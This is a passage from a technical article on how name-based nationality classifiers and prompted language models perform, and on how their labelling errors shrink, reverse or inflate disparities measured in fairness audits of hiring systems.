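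Milica Kovačević's label can also change to Croatia. This would happen if the three countries had equal shares of the training data and she applied to a firm in Zagreb where 90% of applicants are Croatian, 8% Serbian and 2% Russian. The corrected probabilities would be about 90% for Croatia, 10% for Serbia and under 1% for Russia.

The formula assumes that people of a given nationality have the same mix of names in both populations, and that only the sizes of the groups differ. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift. Ye and colleagues made this assumption when they adjusted NamePrism from Internet users to the world population, treating each country's Internet users as a random sample of its people. In their test on 13 groups of email and Twitter names, the adjustment changed the average F1 score by only half a point, but lowered the score for Muslim names by eight points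 and raised the score for Italian names by five.

Job applicants are rarely a random sample of people from their country. If a Vancouver employer's Indian applicants come mostly from Punjab, names such as Kaur and Gill will be far more common among them than in India as a whole, and re-weighting by the number of Indians will not correct this. Age causes a similar problem for NameBERT, whose academic training data contain few Ashleys and Brittanys.

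The auditor also has to know each nationality's share of the applicant pool, but auditors usually use names because they lack nationality data. Some methods estimate the shares from the classifier's own output on the pool, but they need the same assumption about names, as well as calibrated probabilities. Re-weighting also cannot restore a missing label such as "American", because its probability is zero and stays zero under any weight.

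### What the top label leaves out

Most audits need each person in one group, so the last step keeps only the most probable country. If 100 applicants each get 49% for Serbia, 40% for Croatia and 11% for Russia, all of them are counted as Serbs, and the Croats and Russians are missed, as happened to the Ukrainians named Andrey Ivanov. Adding up calibrated probabilities instead would give 49 Serbs, 40 Croats and 11 Russians, which is about right for the group but doesn't show which applicants are from which country.

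The label also omits the classifier's probability, so the auditor's data does not distinguish an applicant with a 49% chance of being Serbian from one with a 97% chance.

The classifier undercounts small countries with larger neighbours the most. If a country ranks second for nearly every name its people have, the classifier will almost never predict it, even if it gives the country a reasonable probability each time. Ghorbanpour and colleagues saw this among Spanish-speaking countries, where the classifier kept predicting a few countries and hardly ever the others. The correct country is often among the lower-ranked ones that are discarded. Inoshita's n-gram model ranked the correct country first for 48% of names and in its top five for 71%.

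NamePrism works down a tree of groups and picks one branch at each level, discarding information each time. Take Savio Fernandes, a name typical of Goa, an Indian state that Portugal once ruled. Suppose the true probabilities are 45% South Asian and 55% Hispanic, which NamePrism's tree divides into Portuguese (30%), Spanish (20%) and Philippine (5%). NamePrism would pick Hispanic and then Portuguese, although South Asian was the most probable final label. Some evidence suggests that choosing in stages lowers accuracy. When Inoshita had the language model GPT-4.1-mini choose a continent, then a region and then a country, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 76% when it chose the country directly.

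### Asking a large language model

A newer method is to give the name to a large language model and ask where the person is from. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave models a person's name, a location and a list of permitted answers, and asked them to reply with only one of those answers. This method requires no labelled names and works for any set of categories. It can also skip the cleaning step. Dasanaike had models sort Lebanese voters into seven religious sects from names in Arabic script, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 64% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

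The models use first names as well as surnames. When Dasanaike withheld the first names of Florida voters, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting race fell by about nine percentage points.

Unlike a trained classifier, a prompted language model usually returns an answer or a ranked list, without probabilities that an auditor could re-weight. Its accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. Six wordings of the prompt gave accuracies from 76% to 81% on a sample of Florida voters, and six models given the same prompt ranged from 62% to 84%. Two auditors using different prompts or models could therefore end up with noticeably different labels.

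Speed and cost matter only for large datasets. Ming and colleagues found that NameBERT processed about 1,800 names per second on a laptop, compared with four or five for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. Those three models cost between $282 and $824 per million names. Labelling 1,000 applicants with any of them would take about four minutes and cost less than a dollar.

### Recognising a person or reading a name

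A language model may also have information about the person named. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026) uses such information to predict nationality. It prompts GPT-4.1-mini once for up to four politicians, scientists or other public figures with the same or a very similar name, and again for up to four athletes or entertainers. The most common nationality among them becomes the label. If the model lists nobody, which happened for about 18% of names, it predicts the country directly.

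The recall step raised accuracy from 75% to 81%. Spelling cannot explain some of the gains. Direct prompting labelled Santokh Singh Matharu Indian, as any classifier that relies on letters probably would, but the recall method correctly labelled him Kenyan. It also correctly labelled Claudio Nasco, whom direct prompting had labelled Italian, as Cuban.

These results probably overstate how accurate the method would be for an auditor. All the test names came from Wikipedia, a standard source of training text for language models, so the model may often have recalled the person in the test. An applicant named Santokh Singh Matharu who has no link to Kenya would also be labelled Kenyan. Inoshita found errors of this kind even among the Wikipedia names. The method labelled Guillermo Cerda, a Mexican, as Chilean and Riad Hammadou, an Algerian, as French. Inoshita attributes such errors to better-known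 people with similar names. Name2Nat has the same weakness because it looks names up in Wikipedia.

Direct prompting may benefit from recognition too, because a model can use information about the person from its training data. GPT-4.1-mini was 76% accurate on Wikipedia names, while GPT-5, a stronger model, was only 59% accurate on the academics' names that Ming and colleagues used. The fame of people on Wikipedia could explain part of that gap. The labels could also explain part of it, because the academics' "nationality" was the country of their institution.

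The evidence suggests that models mostly classify ordinary people from the name itself rather than from memorized records. North Carolina's voter file is freely available online and could be in the training data, whereas Florida's requires a formal request, yet Dasanaike found that Gemini 3 Flash was about 84% accurate in both states. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing people who registered to vote after the model's training data ended with people who had registered long before. The difference in accuracy was within sampling error.

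Those tests concern race in the United States, and they rule out only that the model had memorised individual voters. Even if an applicant does not appear in a model's training data, the model can still associate his name with a famous footballer. An auditor could test for this by randomly pairing first names and surnames from the same country. The new names would keep most of the spelling evidence, but few would belong to famous people. If accuracy dropped sharply on them, the model had probably been recognising people.

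## How accurate the classifiers are, country by country

Classifiers assign about 80% of names correctly when they choose among a dozen broad groups, such as Hispanic or East Asian. When the labels are single countries, published accuracy ranges from about 25% to 80%, depending on the classifier, the source of the test names and the countries the names come from. Each cell of this table gives accuracy, then macro-F1, with the number of possible labels in brackets.

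| Classifier | Test names | Broad groups | Narrower groups | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5, trained by Ghorbanpour and colleagues | Wikipedia | 84%, 0.75 (12) | 81%, 0.73 (30) | 68%, 0.42 (175) |
| NameBERT, trained by Ming and colleagues | Academic authors | 81%, 0.74 (12) | 79%, 0.60 (39) | 70%, 0.35 (99) |
| GPT-5, prompted by Ming and colleagues | Academic authors, up to 50 per country | 79%, 0.76 (12) | 75%, 0.76 (39) | 59%, 0.52 (99) |
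| N-gram model, trained by Inoshita | Wikipedia, 50 to 80 per nationality | 77%, 0.68 (6) | 68%, 0.62 (14) | 48%, 0.47 (99) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted by Inoshita | Same as the row above | 83%, 0.76 (6) | 72%, 0.66 (14) | 76%, 0.77 (99) |

When the classifiers predict single countries instead of 12 groups, ByT5's accuracy falls by 15 points and NameBERT's by 11, but the macro-F1 of each falls by more than 30 points. Macro-F1 weights every country equally, so the larger drop shows that the classifiers do much worse on the average country than on the common ones that supply most of the test names.

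The rows can't be used to rank the classifiers, because the researchers used different names, countries and groups. Inoshita, for example, gave every nationality a similar number of test names, so accuracy and macro-F1 are nearly equal at the country level for every method.

The best classifier for regions may differ from the best one for countries. In tests by Ghorbanpour and colleagues, the simple network fastText scored higher than ByT5 on macro-F1 with 12 groups (0.81 versus 0.75) but lower with 175 countries (0.33 versus 0.42).

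### Names from a new source

A classifier usually does worse on names from a source it was not trained on, and an employer's applicants are nearly always such a source. The most extreme case is Name2Nat, which Ming and colleagues found to be 96% accurate on the Wikipedia names it was trained on, 47% on academic authors, and 33% on a set of academic authors more evenly spread across countries. For that last set, they kept at most 1,000 names per country, and only names that GPT-4o had judged plausible for the country. This made the labels cleaner, so the score probably fell because large countries made up less of the set.

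EthnicSeer, an older classifier with 12 groups, also fell short of its published accuracy of about 85%. It reached 68% on the academic authors.

Later papers have mixed up NamePrism's published scores. Inoshita cites an F1 score of 0.795 for 39 nationalities, but in the original paper by Ye and colleagues, 0.795 is the score for 13 groups on email and Twitter names. The same version of NamePrism scored 0.651 on Wikipedia names with those 13 groups.

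The score for 39 groups, also on email and Twitter names, is 0.806. This is slightly higher than the 13-group score, which is surprising with three times as many groups. The likely explanation is that the 13-group test deliberately included more names from small nationalities, which are harder to classify. Both scores also weight each group by its number of names, so China, India and the Spanish-speaking countries count for far more than Cambodia. Weighting the 39 groups equally would lower the score to about 0.63.

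On academic authors, NamePrism assigned 59% of names to the correct group out of 39, with a weighted F1 score of 0.60. Some of this drop probably comes from the test's labels. NamePrism presumably classifies an author in Chicago named Wang as Chinese and is marked wrong, although many auditors would prefer that answer. NameBERT has an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of labels that the test uses.

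NameBERT has been through the widest range of tests, and its accuracy with broad groups hardly changes between them:

| Test names | 12 groups | 39 groups | 99 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic authors, as collected | 81% | 79% | 70% |
| Academic authors, screened and more even | 82% | 80% | 65% |
| Wikipedia | 81% | 78% | 55% |
| Invented by a language model, 100 per country | 79% | 72% | 40% |

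With 99 countries, accuracy falls by 30 points from the top row to the bottom row. The invented names are an artificial test, but the Wikipedia names belong to real people, and accuracy on them drops to 55%. An auditor who relies on NameBERT's headline figure of 70% could easily overestimate accuracy on a new set of names by 15 points.

ByT5's accuracy fell much less on names from outside Wikipedia. Ghorbanpour and colleagues tested the model on the names of 42,413 athletes and 1,547 members of an international association of population researchers. It identified the country of 66% of people in both groups, compared with 68% for Wikipedia names. The researchers credit their large training set and the network's design. The mix of countries may also have helped, since the largest groups of athletes came from Indonesia, South Korea and China, where names are fairly distinctive.

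The population researchers had reported their own nationality, so this is the test that comes closest to measuring what most auditors want to know. But it covers only nationalities that ByT5 can predict, which excludes Americans, Canadians and Australians. If one applicant in five were American, ByT5 would get all of them wrong, and 66% accuracy on everyone else would mean 53% overall.

### The best and worst countries

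Ghorbanpour and colleagues report F1 scores ranging from 94% for Japan to 5% for Montenegro. They included only countries with at least 200 names in the Wikipedia test, so scores for some smaller countries may be even lower. Four of the ten countries with the highest scores are in the East Asian group, and six of the ten with the lowest scores are in the Hispanic group.

ByT5 put about 87% of Hispanic names in the right broad group, and at the next level it correctly labelled more than 80% of Spanish names and of Portuguese names. It failed when it had to choose among countries that share names, such as Guatemala, Mexico and the Dominican Republic. It had the same problem with English names and with the names of Dutch-speaking Belgians. For example, it labelled the Belgian writer Bob van Laerhoven as Dutch.

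A shortage of training names lowers accuracy too. Ming and colleagues classed countries as rare if they had fewer than 6,000 names in their academic data, and as common otherwise. On the screened test set, NameBERT was right for 70% of names from common countries and 48% of names from rare ones. Adding thousands of names invented by GPT-5 to the training data raised accuracy for rare countries only to about 51%.

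Inoshita found smaller gaps between common and rare nationalities. GPT-4.1-mini was 79% accurate for the most common third of nationalities and 72% for the least common third. XLM-RoBERTa scored 48% and 37%, and the n-gram model scored 47% on both. However, Inoshita had dropped every nationality with fewer than 500 names, so the least common third were not very rare.

Both papers also report macro-F1 separately for common and rare countries, but those figures look wrong. The language models in Inoshita's paper score at most 0.44 on common nationalities and 0.31 on rare ones, yet up to 0.78 on all nationalities combined. The calculation for each group probably includes nationalities outside it and scores them as zero. The accuracy figures don't have this problem.

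A classifier's accuracy for a country can depend more on how distinctive the country's names are than on how many of them it learned from. Ye and colleagues had 68,000 South Korean names and 242,000 Malaysian names, but NamePrism's F1 score was 0.86 for South Korea and 0.48 for Malaysia. Many Malaysians have Chinese, Indian or Arabic names, so extra data would probably help less there. NamePrism's lowest scores were for the Maghreb (0.15), Cambodia (0.16) and Central Asia (0.20). All three had few names in the data, and those names resembled the names of larger groups.

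### Which countries the classifiers confuse

Inoshita lists the ten most frequent confusions for a language model and for a trained classifier. Both sorted the same 7,534 Wikipedia names.

| GPT-4.1-mini | Names | XLM-RoBERTa | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| English labelled British | 67 | Belarusian labelled Russian | 25 |
| Tamil labelled Indian | 60 | Moldovan labelled Romanian | 22 |
| Welsh labelled British | 46 | Brazilian labelled Portuguese | 21 |
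| Uruguayan labelled Argentine | 29 | Czech labelled Slovak | 21 |
| Belarusian labelled Russian | 25 | Peruvian labelled Mexican | 20 |
| Cuban labelled Mexican | 24 | Austrian labelled German | 20 |
| Jamaican labelled American | 24 | Tunisian labelled Moroccan | 20 |
| Taiwanese labelled Chinese | 22 | German labelled Austrian | 20 |
| Australian labelled American | 22 | Kenyan labelled Ugandan | 19 |
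| Paraguayan labelled Argentine | 22 | Ecuadorian labelled Mexican | 19 |

GPT-4.1-mini labelled at least 36% of the Uruguayan names as Argentine and at least 30% of the Jamaican names as American. These percentages are lower bounds because they assume 80 names per nationality, the most that any nationality had in the test.

The language model's three most frequent confusions arise because the list of labels includes both countries and peoples inside them, so they are not really mistakes about nationality. Counting those 173 answers as correct would raise the model's accuracy from 76% to 78%.

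In all ten of its confusions, the language model mistakes members of a smaller group for members of a larger or more prominent one. For example, it labels Uruguayans as Argentine and Taiwanese as Chinese. The model seems to have learned a base rate from its training text that favours the country people write about more. XLM-RoBERTa was trained on similar numbers of names for each nationality, and its errors go both ways, with 20 Austrians labelled German and 20 Germans labelled Austrian.

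Inoshita suggests that XLM-RoBERTa labelled so many Peruvians and Ecuadorians Mexican because Mexicans were frequent in the training data, but that can't be the main reason. Inoshita capped every nationality at 800 names, about 640 of them for training, and the totals for South America imply that Peru and Ecuador each had at least 525. Mexican names may overlap with those of more nationalities, or Mexico may appear more often in the text on which XLM-RoBERTa was first trained.

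Merging labels can remove a larger share of the language model's errors than of XLM-RoBERTa's. The ten confusions in the table account for 19% of the language model's errors but only 5% of XLM-RoBERTa's, which are spread over many more pairs of countries.

Some errors also reflect real ancestry. When Inoshita compared 15 nationalities separately, XLM-RoBERTa labelled 29% of the Chileans Basque. Many Chileans have Basque surnames because Basques settled there in large numbers, so the misclassified surnames are probably Basque in origin.

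### A commercial tool in 2023

NamSor is a commercial service that labels names by country, ethnicity or continent. In *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin*, published in November 2023, Paul Sebo of the University of Geneva tested it on 88,699 authors of medical papers. The service may have improved since then.

Sebo used the country of each author's university as the correct answer. To make that reasonable, he chose 22 countries where migrants were less than 2.5% of the population, and he estimated that fewer than 5% of the authors were foreign. This choice excluded the UK, the United States, Germany and France, which an auditor might well use as the comparison group.

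NamSor gave the right country for 73% of the authors. Its recall was highest for Vietnam and Pakistan (both 94%), followed by Poland, Ethiopia and Egypt (all about 91%). It was 44% for Tanzania, 31% for Nepal, 27% for Iraq, and zero for Brazil, Mexico, Cuba and the Philippines. NamSor labelled most of the Brazilians Portuguese and most of the Mexicans and Cubans Spanish.

The overall figure depends heavily on Poland, which supplied a fifth of the authors. If each of the 22 countries counted equally, NamSor's average recall would be 59%. Sebo recommends merging Portugal with Brazil, and Spain with Spanish-speaking America. That raises the overall share of correct labels to 80%, but it prevents an auditor from comparing Mexicans with Spaniards.

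Results for one tool say little about another, even for the same country. These are the six countries for which both NamSor and NamePrism have separate figures:

| Country | NamSor's recall, medical authors | NamePrism's F1, email and Twitter names |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 94% | 0.91 |
| Pakistan | 94% | 0.45 |
| Japan | 86% | 0.84 |
| Bangladesh | 78% | 0.58 |
| Indonesia | 78% | 0.87 |
| Philippines | 0% | 0.72 |

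F1, unlike recall, also falls when a tool labels Indians or Bangladeshis as Pakistani, which probably explains part of the gap for Pakistan. Still, an auditor studying Filipinos could have used NamePrism but not NamSor, which would have found none of them.

NamSor gives a probability with each label, so an auditor can discard the doubtful ones. When Sebo kept only labels with a probability of at least 50%, the error rate for countries fell from 27% to 19%, but 18% of the authors had no label. With a minimum of 70%, the error rate was 15%, and a third of the authors had no label.

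Inoshita cites NamSor's error rates as 19.5% for countries and 12.6% for continents but doesn't mention that these rates exclude the doubtful names. For all authors, the rates were 27.3% for countries and 16.0% for continents.

Discarding names with low probabilities also changes the mix of nationalities in the sample. At the 70% minimum, Sebo kept 80% of the Polish authors, and NamSor classified 97% of them correctly. He kept only 20% of the Nepali authors, and NamSor classified 32% of them correctly, hardly better than without the minimum. A high probability was therefore almost useless as a sign that NamSor had classified a Nepali author correctly.

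### Language models on famous and ordinary names

On Inoshita's Wikipedia names, GPT-4.1-mini's 76% came from a simple instruction, while the best of six trained classifiers reached only 48%.

The wording of the instruction made a moderate difference. Accuracy was 78% when Inoshita had the model review its first answer, 73% when he included 14 worked examples, and 71% when he asked it to reason step by step. He suggests that the examples may have drawn the model towards particular patterns, and that the reasoning may have committed it to a wrong idea early on.

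Inoshita attributes the language model's lead to what it learned in training. That is surely part of the explanation, but the trained classifiers had only about 600 names per nationality to learn from. ByT5 learned from more than two million names and reached 68% on Wikipedia names, choosing from a longer list of countries. The two tests had different mixes of countries, so we can't tell from them exactly how much of the gap more data would close.

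Language models were less accurate on academic authors. Ming and colleagues measured 59% for GPT-5, 54% for GPT-4o and 47% for Claude 3.5. NameBERT scored 70%, but its test contained mostly names from large countries, while the language models were tested on at most 50 names from each country. The scores therefore don't show that NameBERT is better than GPT-5. GPT-5's macro-F1 of 0.52, against 0.35 for NameBERT, suggests that it may be the better choice for rare countries, but the difference between the tests affects this comparison too.

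GPT-5 scored 17 points lower on academics than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did on people from Wikipedia. Two likely reasons are that people on Wikipedia are famous and that the academics were labeled by where they work.

Taking equal numbers of academics from each country probably made the labels less reliable, because it gave more weight to African countries, where GPT-4o rated the fewest labels as plausible.

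The choice of countries may also matter. Both tests weighted countries roughly equally, but the academic list includes countries with little data, such as Bhutan and North Korea, while Inoshita's list leaves out the rarest nationalities.

The types of error roughly indicate how much each reason contributes. GPT-4.1-mini put 14% of the Wikipedia names in the wrong region, and another 10% in the right region but the wrong country. GPT-5 put 21% of the academics in the wrong one of 12 groups, and another 20% in the right group but the wrong country. Labels based on workplaces should mainly add errors of region or group, as when a Chinese chemist who works in Lyon is labelled French.

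Fame explains better than they do why confusion between related countries doubled, because a model that recognises a Uruguayan footballer doesn't have to distinguish Uruguayan names from Argentine ones. The regions and groups in the two tests differ, so this is suggestive at best. But for ordinary job applicants, 59% seems a safer guess than 76% for models of that generation. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

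### Are a language model's errors near misses?

Inoshita argues that language models tend to make "near-miss" errors, getting the nationality wrong but the region right, whereas trained classifiers more often get both wrong. This would matter to an auditor because, in most audits, confusing Uruguay with Argentina is less serious than confusing Uruguay with Italy.

The main evidence is that GPT-4.1-mini predicted the correct region "in 86.2% of cases" even when it got the nationality wrong. But Inoshita's own counts contradict this:

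| | GPT-4.1-mini | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Right nationality | 5,703 | 3,292 |
| Wrong nationality, right region | 788 | 1,743 |
| Wrong nationality, wrong region | 1,043 | 2,499 |
| Right region, as a share of all names | 86% | 67% |
| Right region, as a share of wrong nationalities | 43% | 41% |

GPT-4.1-mini's 86% accuracy on region includes the 5,703 names whose nationality it got right. Among the 1,831 names whose nationality it got wrong, it chose the right region for 788, or 43%. The figure for XLM-RoBERTa was 41%, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

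Inoshita also compares the 15 most frequent confusions of each model and finds that ten of the language model's (67%) were within one region, compared with nine of XLM-RoBERTa's (60%).

The second paper by Inoshita has similar counts for three trained classifiers, three ways of prompting GPT-4.1-mini, and the method that recalls famous people. For all seven methods, between 38% and 43% of the wrong answers were in the right region, whereas a wrong country picked at random would be in the right region only about 9% of the time. The language model puts only 14% of all names in the wrong region, compared with 33% for XLM-RoBERTa, because it makes fewer errors overall.

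These shares also depend on how Inoshita grouped countries into regions. The regions are mostly geographical, so labelling a Brazilian as Portuguese or a Cuban as Mexican counts as a complete miss. If the groups were based on language, both errors would count as near misses.

An auditor who needs only regions should ask a language model for the country and then group the answers. When Inoshita asked GPT-4.1-mini directly for one of 14 regions, it was right for 72% of names. Its nationality answers were right for 76% of the same names and fell in the right region for 86%. Inoshita suggests that the model was already near its ceiling, but that can't explain a lower score on an easier task. A more likely reason is that the model did not know which countries belonged to which of Inoshita's regions. XLM-RoBERTa, which could learn the boundaries from its training data, scored about the same either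 way, with 69% when it predicted regions directly and 67% when it predicted nationalities first.

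## How wrong labels change an estimated disparity

The average score of the people labelled "Nigeria" is the average of a mixed group. In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, the classifier gave that label to 120 Nigerians, 25 Britons and 15 Ghanaians. Suppose that Britons truly average 68 points, Nigerians 61 and Ghanaians 64. Suppose also that, within each nationality, the people it mislabels score the same on average as the people it labels correctly. Then the people labelled Nigerian average

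(120 × 61 + 25 × 68 + 15 × 64) / 160 = 62.4 points,

and the people labelled British average 67.7. The auditor reports a disparity of 5.3 points, although the true one is 7.

The same calculation works for any number of countries. If μ(c) is the true average outcome for people from country c, the average for people with label j is

average(j) = Σ_c P(c | label j) · μ(c),

where P(c | label j) is the share of people with label j who come from country c. These shares come from a column of the confusion matrix, so, like precision, they depend on who applied.

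The formula holds only if labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same nationality. Epidemiologists call such errors *non-differential*. They have long had the same problem when sorting people by imperfect records of diet or exposure to air pollution.

### One nationality against everyone else

Many audits compare one nationality with all the other applicants. Let P₁ be the precision of the label for that nationality, and P₀ the precision of the label "everyone else", meaning the share of people with that label who really do come from other countries. If the true averages are μ₁ and μ₀, the two labelled groups average

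P₁μ₁ + (1 − P₁)μ₀ and (1 − P₀)μ₁ + P₀μ₀,

and the difference between them simplifies to

(P₁ + P₀ − 1)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The true disparity is μ₁ − μ₀, so the attenuation factor is P₁ + P₀ − 1. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, a study of labels produced by language models, Farahat (2026) credits this result to a 1973 paper by Aigner.

The factor is 1 if every label is right, 0 if the labels are random, and negative only if the classifier does worse than guessing. With a classifier that does better than guessing, non-differential errors make a disparity between two groups look smaller, but they don't reverse it or create one where none exists. People therefore often assume that a gap found with noisy labels must be real and is probably larger than it looks, but this can be wrong if there are more than two nationalities or if the errors are related to the outcome.

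### The same classifier in different pools

A classifier might correctly label 70% of the people of some nationality and wrongly give the same label to 1% of everyone else. If 200 of 10,000 applicants have that nationality, it would label 140 of them correctly and mislabel 98 of the other 9,800. The precision of the label is then 140 / 238, or 59%. The remaining 9,762 people include the 60 members it missed, so the precision of "everyone else" is 99.4%. The attenuation factor is 0.588 + 0.994 − 1 = 0.58, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 5.8.

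The factor changes with the nationality's share of the applicants, even though recall and the false-positive rate stay the same:

| Share of applicants | Precision of the label | Precision of "everyone else" | Attenuation factor | A 10-point gap appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% | 99.8% | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| 2% | 59% | 99.4% | 0.58 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 89% | 96.7% | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 95% | 93.0% | 0.88 | 8.8 |
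| 50% | 99% | 76.7% | 0.75 | 7.5 |

When a nationality is rare, false positives cause most of the distortion, because even 1% of a very large group can outnumber the real members. If the nationality makes up 2% of applicants, halving the false-positive rate would raise the factor to 0.73, whereas perfect recall would raise it only to 0.67. At 50%, missed members cause most of the distortion, because they make up almost a quarter of the people labeled "everyone else".

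An auditor who knows the recall R and the false-positive rate f can calculate the factor directly as

(R − f) · p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)],

where p is the nationality's true share of the applicants and q is the share who receive its label.

If two employers use equally biased systems, and the nationality makes up 2% of applicants at one and 20% at the other, the auditor would report gaps of 5.8 and 8.8 points and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the second system is worse. Similarly, ranking countries by reported gap at one employer partly ranks them by how common their applicants are and how distinctive their names are.

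Farahat's data show the same arithmetic in job advertisements. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn postings as remote or not, and Farahat sorted them into ten equal groups by how likely similar jobs were to be remote. In the group where remote work was rarest, the model wrongly labelled 10 of 3,502 non-remote postings (0.3%) as remote, but those 10 were 38% of all the postings it labelled remote. In the group where remote work was most common, it mislabelled 2.3% of non-remote postings, but only 7% of its remote labels were wrong.

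These counts treat the employer's "remote" field as the truth. When Farahat checked the text of the postings, 86% of the apparent false positives were in fact remote. The counts therefore illustrate how rarity lowers precision, but they are a poor measure of the model's actual precision.

### Smaller gaps need larger samples

With an attenuation factor of 0.58, an auditor needs about three times as many people as with correct labels to have the same chance of detecting a disparity. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 / 0.58², or about 3.

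For example, suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the comparison group is so large that its average is almost exact. With perfect labels, about 31 people of the nationality would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. With a factor of 0.58, the auditor would need about 93 people with the label.

A larger sample restores the chance of detecting a gap, but it does not correct the estimate of the gap's size. In *Reflection on modern methods*, van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) call it a myth that large numbers compensate for measurement error, because more data only brings the estimate closer to the wrong value. With a million applicants, the auditor in this example would report 5.8 points with a very narrow margin of error. Farahat drew 200 samples from the LinkedIn data, each as large as the original, and calculated the usual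 95% confidence interval for the remote pay gap in each. None of the intervals contained the true value.

In a small sample, the reported gap can also be too large by chance. Non-differential error is defined by probabilities, so its effect in any one study is not completely predictable (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2021). In the example, if the auditor had only 31 people with the label, about one audit in eight would report a gap of more than 10 points.

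Selective reporting makes this worse. With 31 people, only gaps of about 7 points or more are statistically significant, so an auditor who publishes only significant results will never report a gap as small as the 5.8 points that the labels produce on average.

### Comparing three or more countries

With three countries, even non-differential errors can reverse a disparity. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 50% of applicants from country A, 45% from B and 30% from C, and 40% of the people labelled A come from C. The shortlisting rate for label A is then 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42%, which is lower than B's 45%. The auditor would report that the tool favours B over A, when it actually favours A over B.

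A and C could be Portugal and Brazil, for instance, since NamSor labelled most Brazilian authors Portuguese. The reversal happens once more than a quarter of the people labelled A come from C, so a more accurate label than this one can also cause it.

What happens to the gap between A and B depends on where the people from C end up:

| People from C make up | Label A | Label B | Gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
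| Neither label (the truth) | 50% | 45% | +5 |
| 40% of label A | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| 40% of label B | 50% | 39% | +11 |
| 40% of both labels | 42% | 39% | +3 |

Only the last row looks like ordinary attenuation, with a factor of 0.6. In general, the gap between two labels is

Σ_c [P(c | label A) − P(c | label B)] · μ(c),

so it depends on how the system treats every country whose people received either label, including countries that the auditor never meant to study.

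Errors can also make a model appear to penalize a group that it doesn't. In a pool of 1,000 Russians and 60 Belarusians, a classifier that labels every Belarusian correctly but mislabels 4% of the Russians as Belarusian will give that label to 100 people, 40 of them Russian. If the audited model takes 10 points off Russians and none off Belarusians, Belarusians will appear to lose 4 points on average.

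When labeling errors are non-differential, the average outcome for each label is a weighted average of the true countries' averages, so it can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. Such errors can't exaggerate the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated countries, but they can make a country between those extremes appear better or worse off than it is.

The epidemiology paper *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect toward the null value?* (Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin, 1990) gave examples with more than two levels of exposure in which misclassification exaggerated the estimated risk for an intermediate level or reversed its direction. In two other examples, risk truly changed in one direction as exposure increased, but the errors made it appear to change in the other.

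### When the errors are related to the outcome

Labelling error is *differential* if it is related to the outcome even among people of the same true nationality. Differential error can inflate the estimated disparity even when only two groups are compared.

Suppose that 900 applicants are British and average 68 points, and 100 are Nigerian. Seventy of the Nigerians have Igbo or Yoruba names and average 58 points, while the other 30 have names like David Johnson and average 68. Nigerians as a whole average 61, so the true disparity is 7 points. The classifier labels those 30 British and makes no other mistakes. Applicants labelled Nigerian then average 58 and those labelled British still average 68, so the auditor reports a disparity of 10 points.

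Farahat gives an exact formula for one group against everyone else, which adds two terms to the attenuated disparity:

reported disparity = (P₁ + P₀ − 1)(μ₁ − μ₀) + k₁D₁ + k₀D₀.

D₁ is the average outcome of the members whom the classifier finds minus that of the members it misses. D₀ is the average outcome of outsiders who wrongly receive the label minus that of outsiders who don't. The weights are

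k₁ = P₁(1 − R) + (1 − P₀)R and k₀ = (1 − P₁)(1 − f) + P₀f.

In the example, the attenuation factor of 0.968 reduces the 7-point deficit to 6.8 points. D₁ is 58 − 68 = −10 and k₁ is 0.32, so their product adds 3.2 points to the deficit. There are no false positives, so k₀ is zero and the total is 10 points.

The 30 missed Nigerians are only 3% of the people labelled British, and a random 30 would have barely changed the estimated disparity. When precision is high, however, k₁ is close to the share of group members who are missed, here 30%. An auditor who checks only whether the people labelled Nigerian are Nigerian would find a precision of 100% and no sign of a problem.

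Differential error can also shrink a disparity, as it did in the LinkedIn data. The language model missed 55% of the remote postings, and those it missed paid about 8% more than similar postings it caught. It tended to miss long postings that mentioned remote work only once, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. Farahat estimated that remote jobs paid about 9% more than others using the model's labels, and 15% more using corrected labels. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the error in the pay estimate disappeared.

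A name classifier's errors can be differential even if the classifier doesn't use the applicants' scores. Van Smeden and colleagues give a medical example in which researchers ask people about their family history of a disease before anyone falls ill. People with a strong family history may remember it more accurately, and they are also more likely to get the disease, so the errors are related to an outcome that nobody has observed yet. Anything that affects both the spelling of a name and the score, such as religion, social class or a parent's migration, can have the same effect.

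Even labelling errors that are nearly unrelated to the outcome can exaggerate a disparity. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be*, a brief report in epidemiology, gives examples in which a slight relationship between the errors and the outcome meant that the bias could no longer be assumed to shrink the estimate. This matters most when the true disparity is small. If Nigerians truly score 1 point lower than Britons on average, and the 30% whom the classifier misses score 2 points higher than the 70% it finds, the people labelled Nigerian will appear to score about 1.6 points lower than Britons.

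Merging countries can turn non-differential errors into differential ones, a risk van Smeden and colleagues warn of for merging categories in general. In the pool of 1,000, the errors were unrelated to scores within each of the three nationalities. If the auditor compares Nigerians with everyone else, the attenuation factor is 0.71, which would shrink the true gap from 6.8 points to 4.8 if the errors were still non-differential. The measured gap is 5.2 because 15 of the 40 non-Nigerians labelled Nigerian are Ghanaian, a much larger share than among all non-Nigerians, and Ghanaians score lower than Britons.

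### Hard labels above a threshold

Chen and colleagues compared two ways of using a classifier's probabilities. The *thresholded estimator* labels a person only if the probability exceeds a threshold q of at least 50%. It drops everyone else from the audit and compares the average outcomes of the labelled groups.

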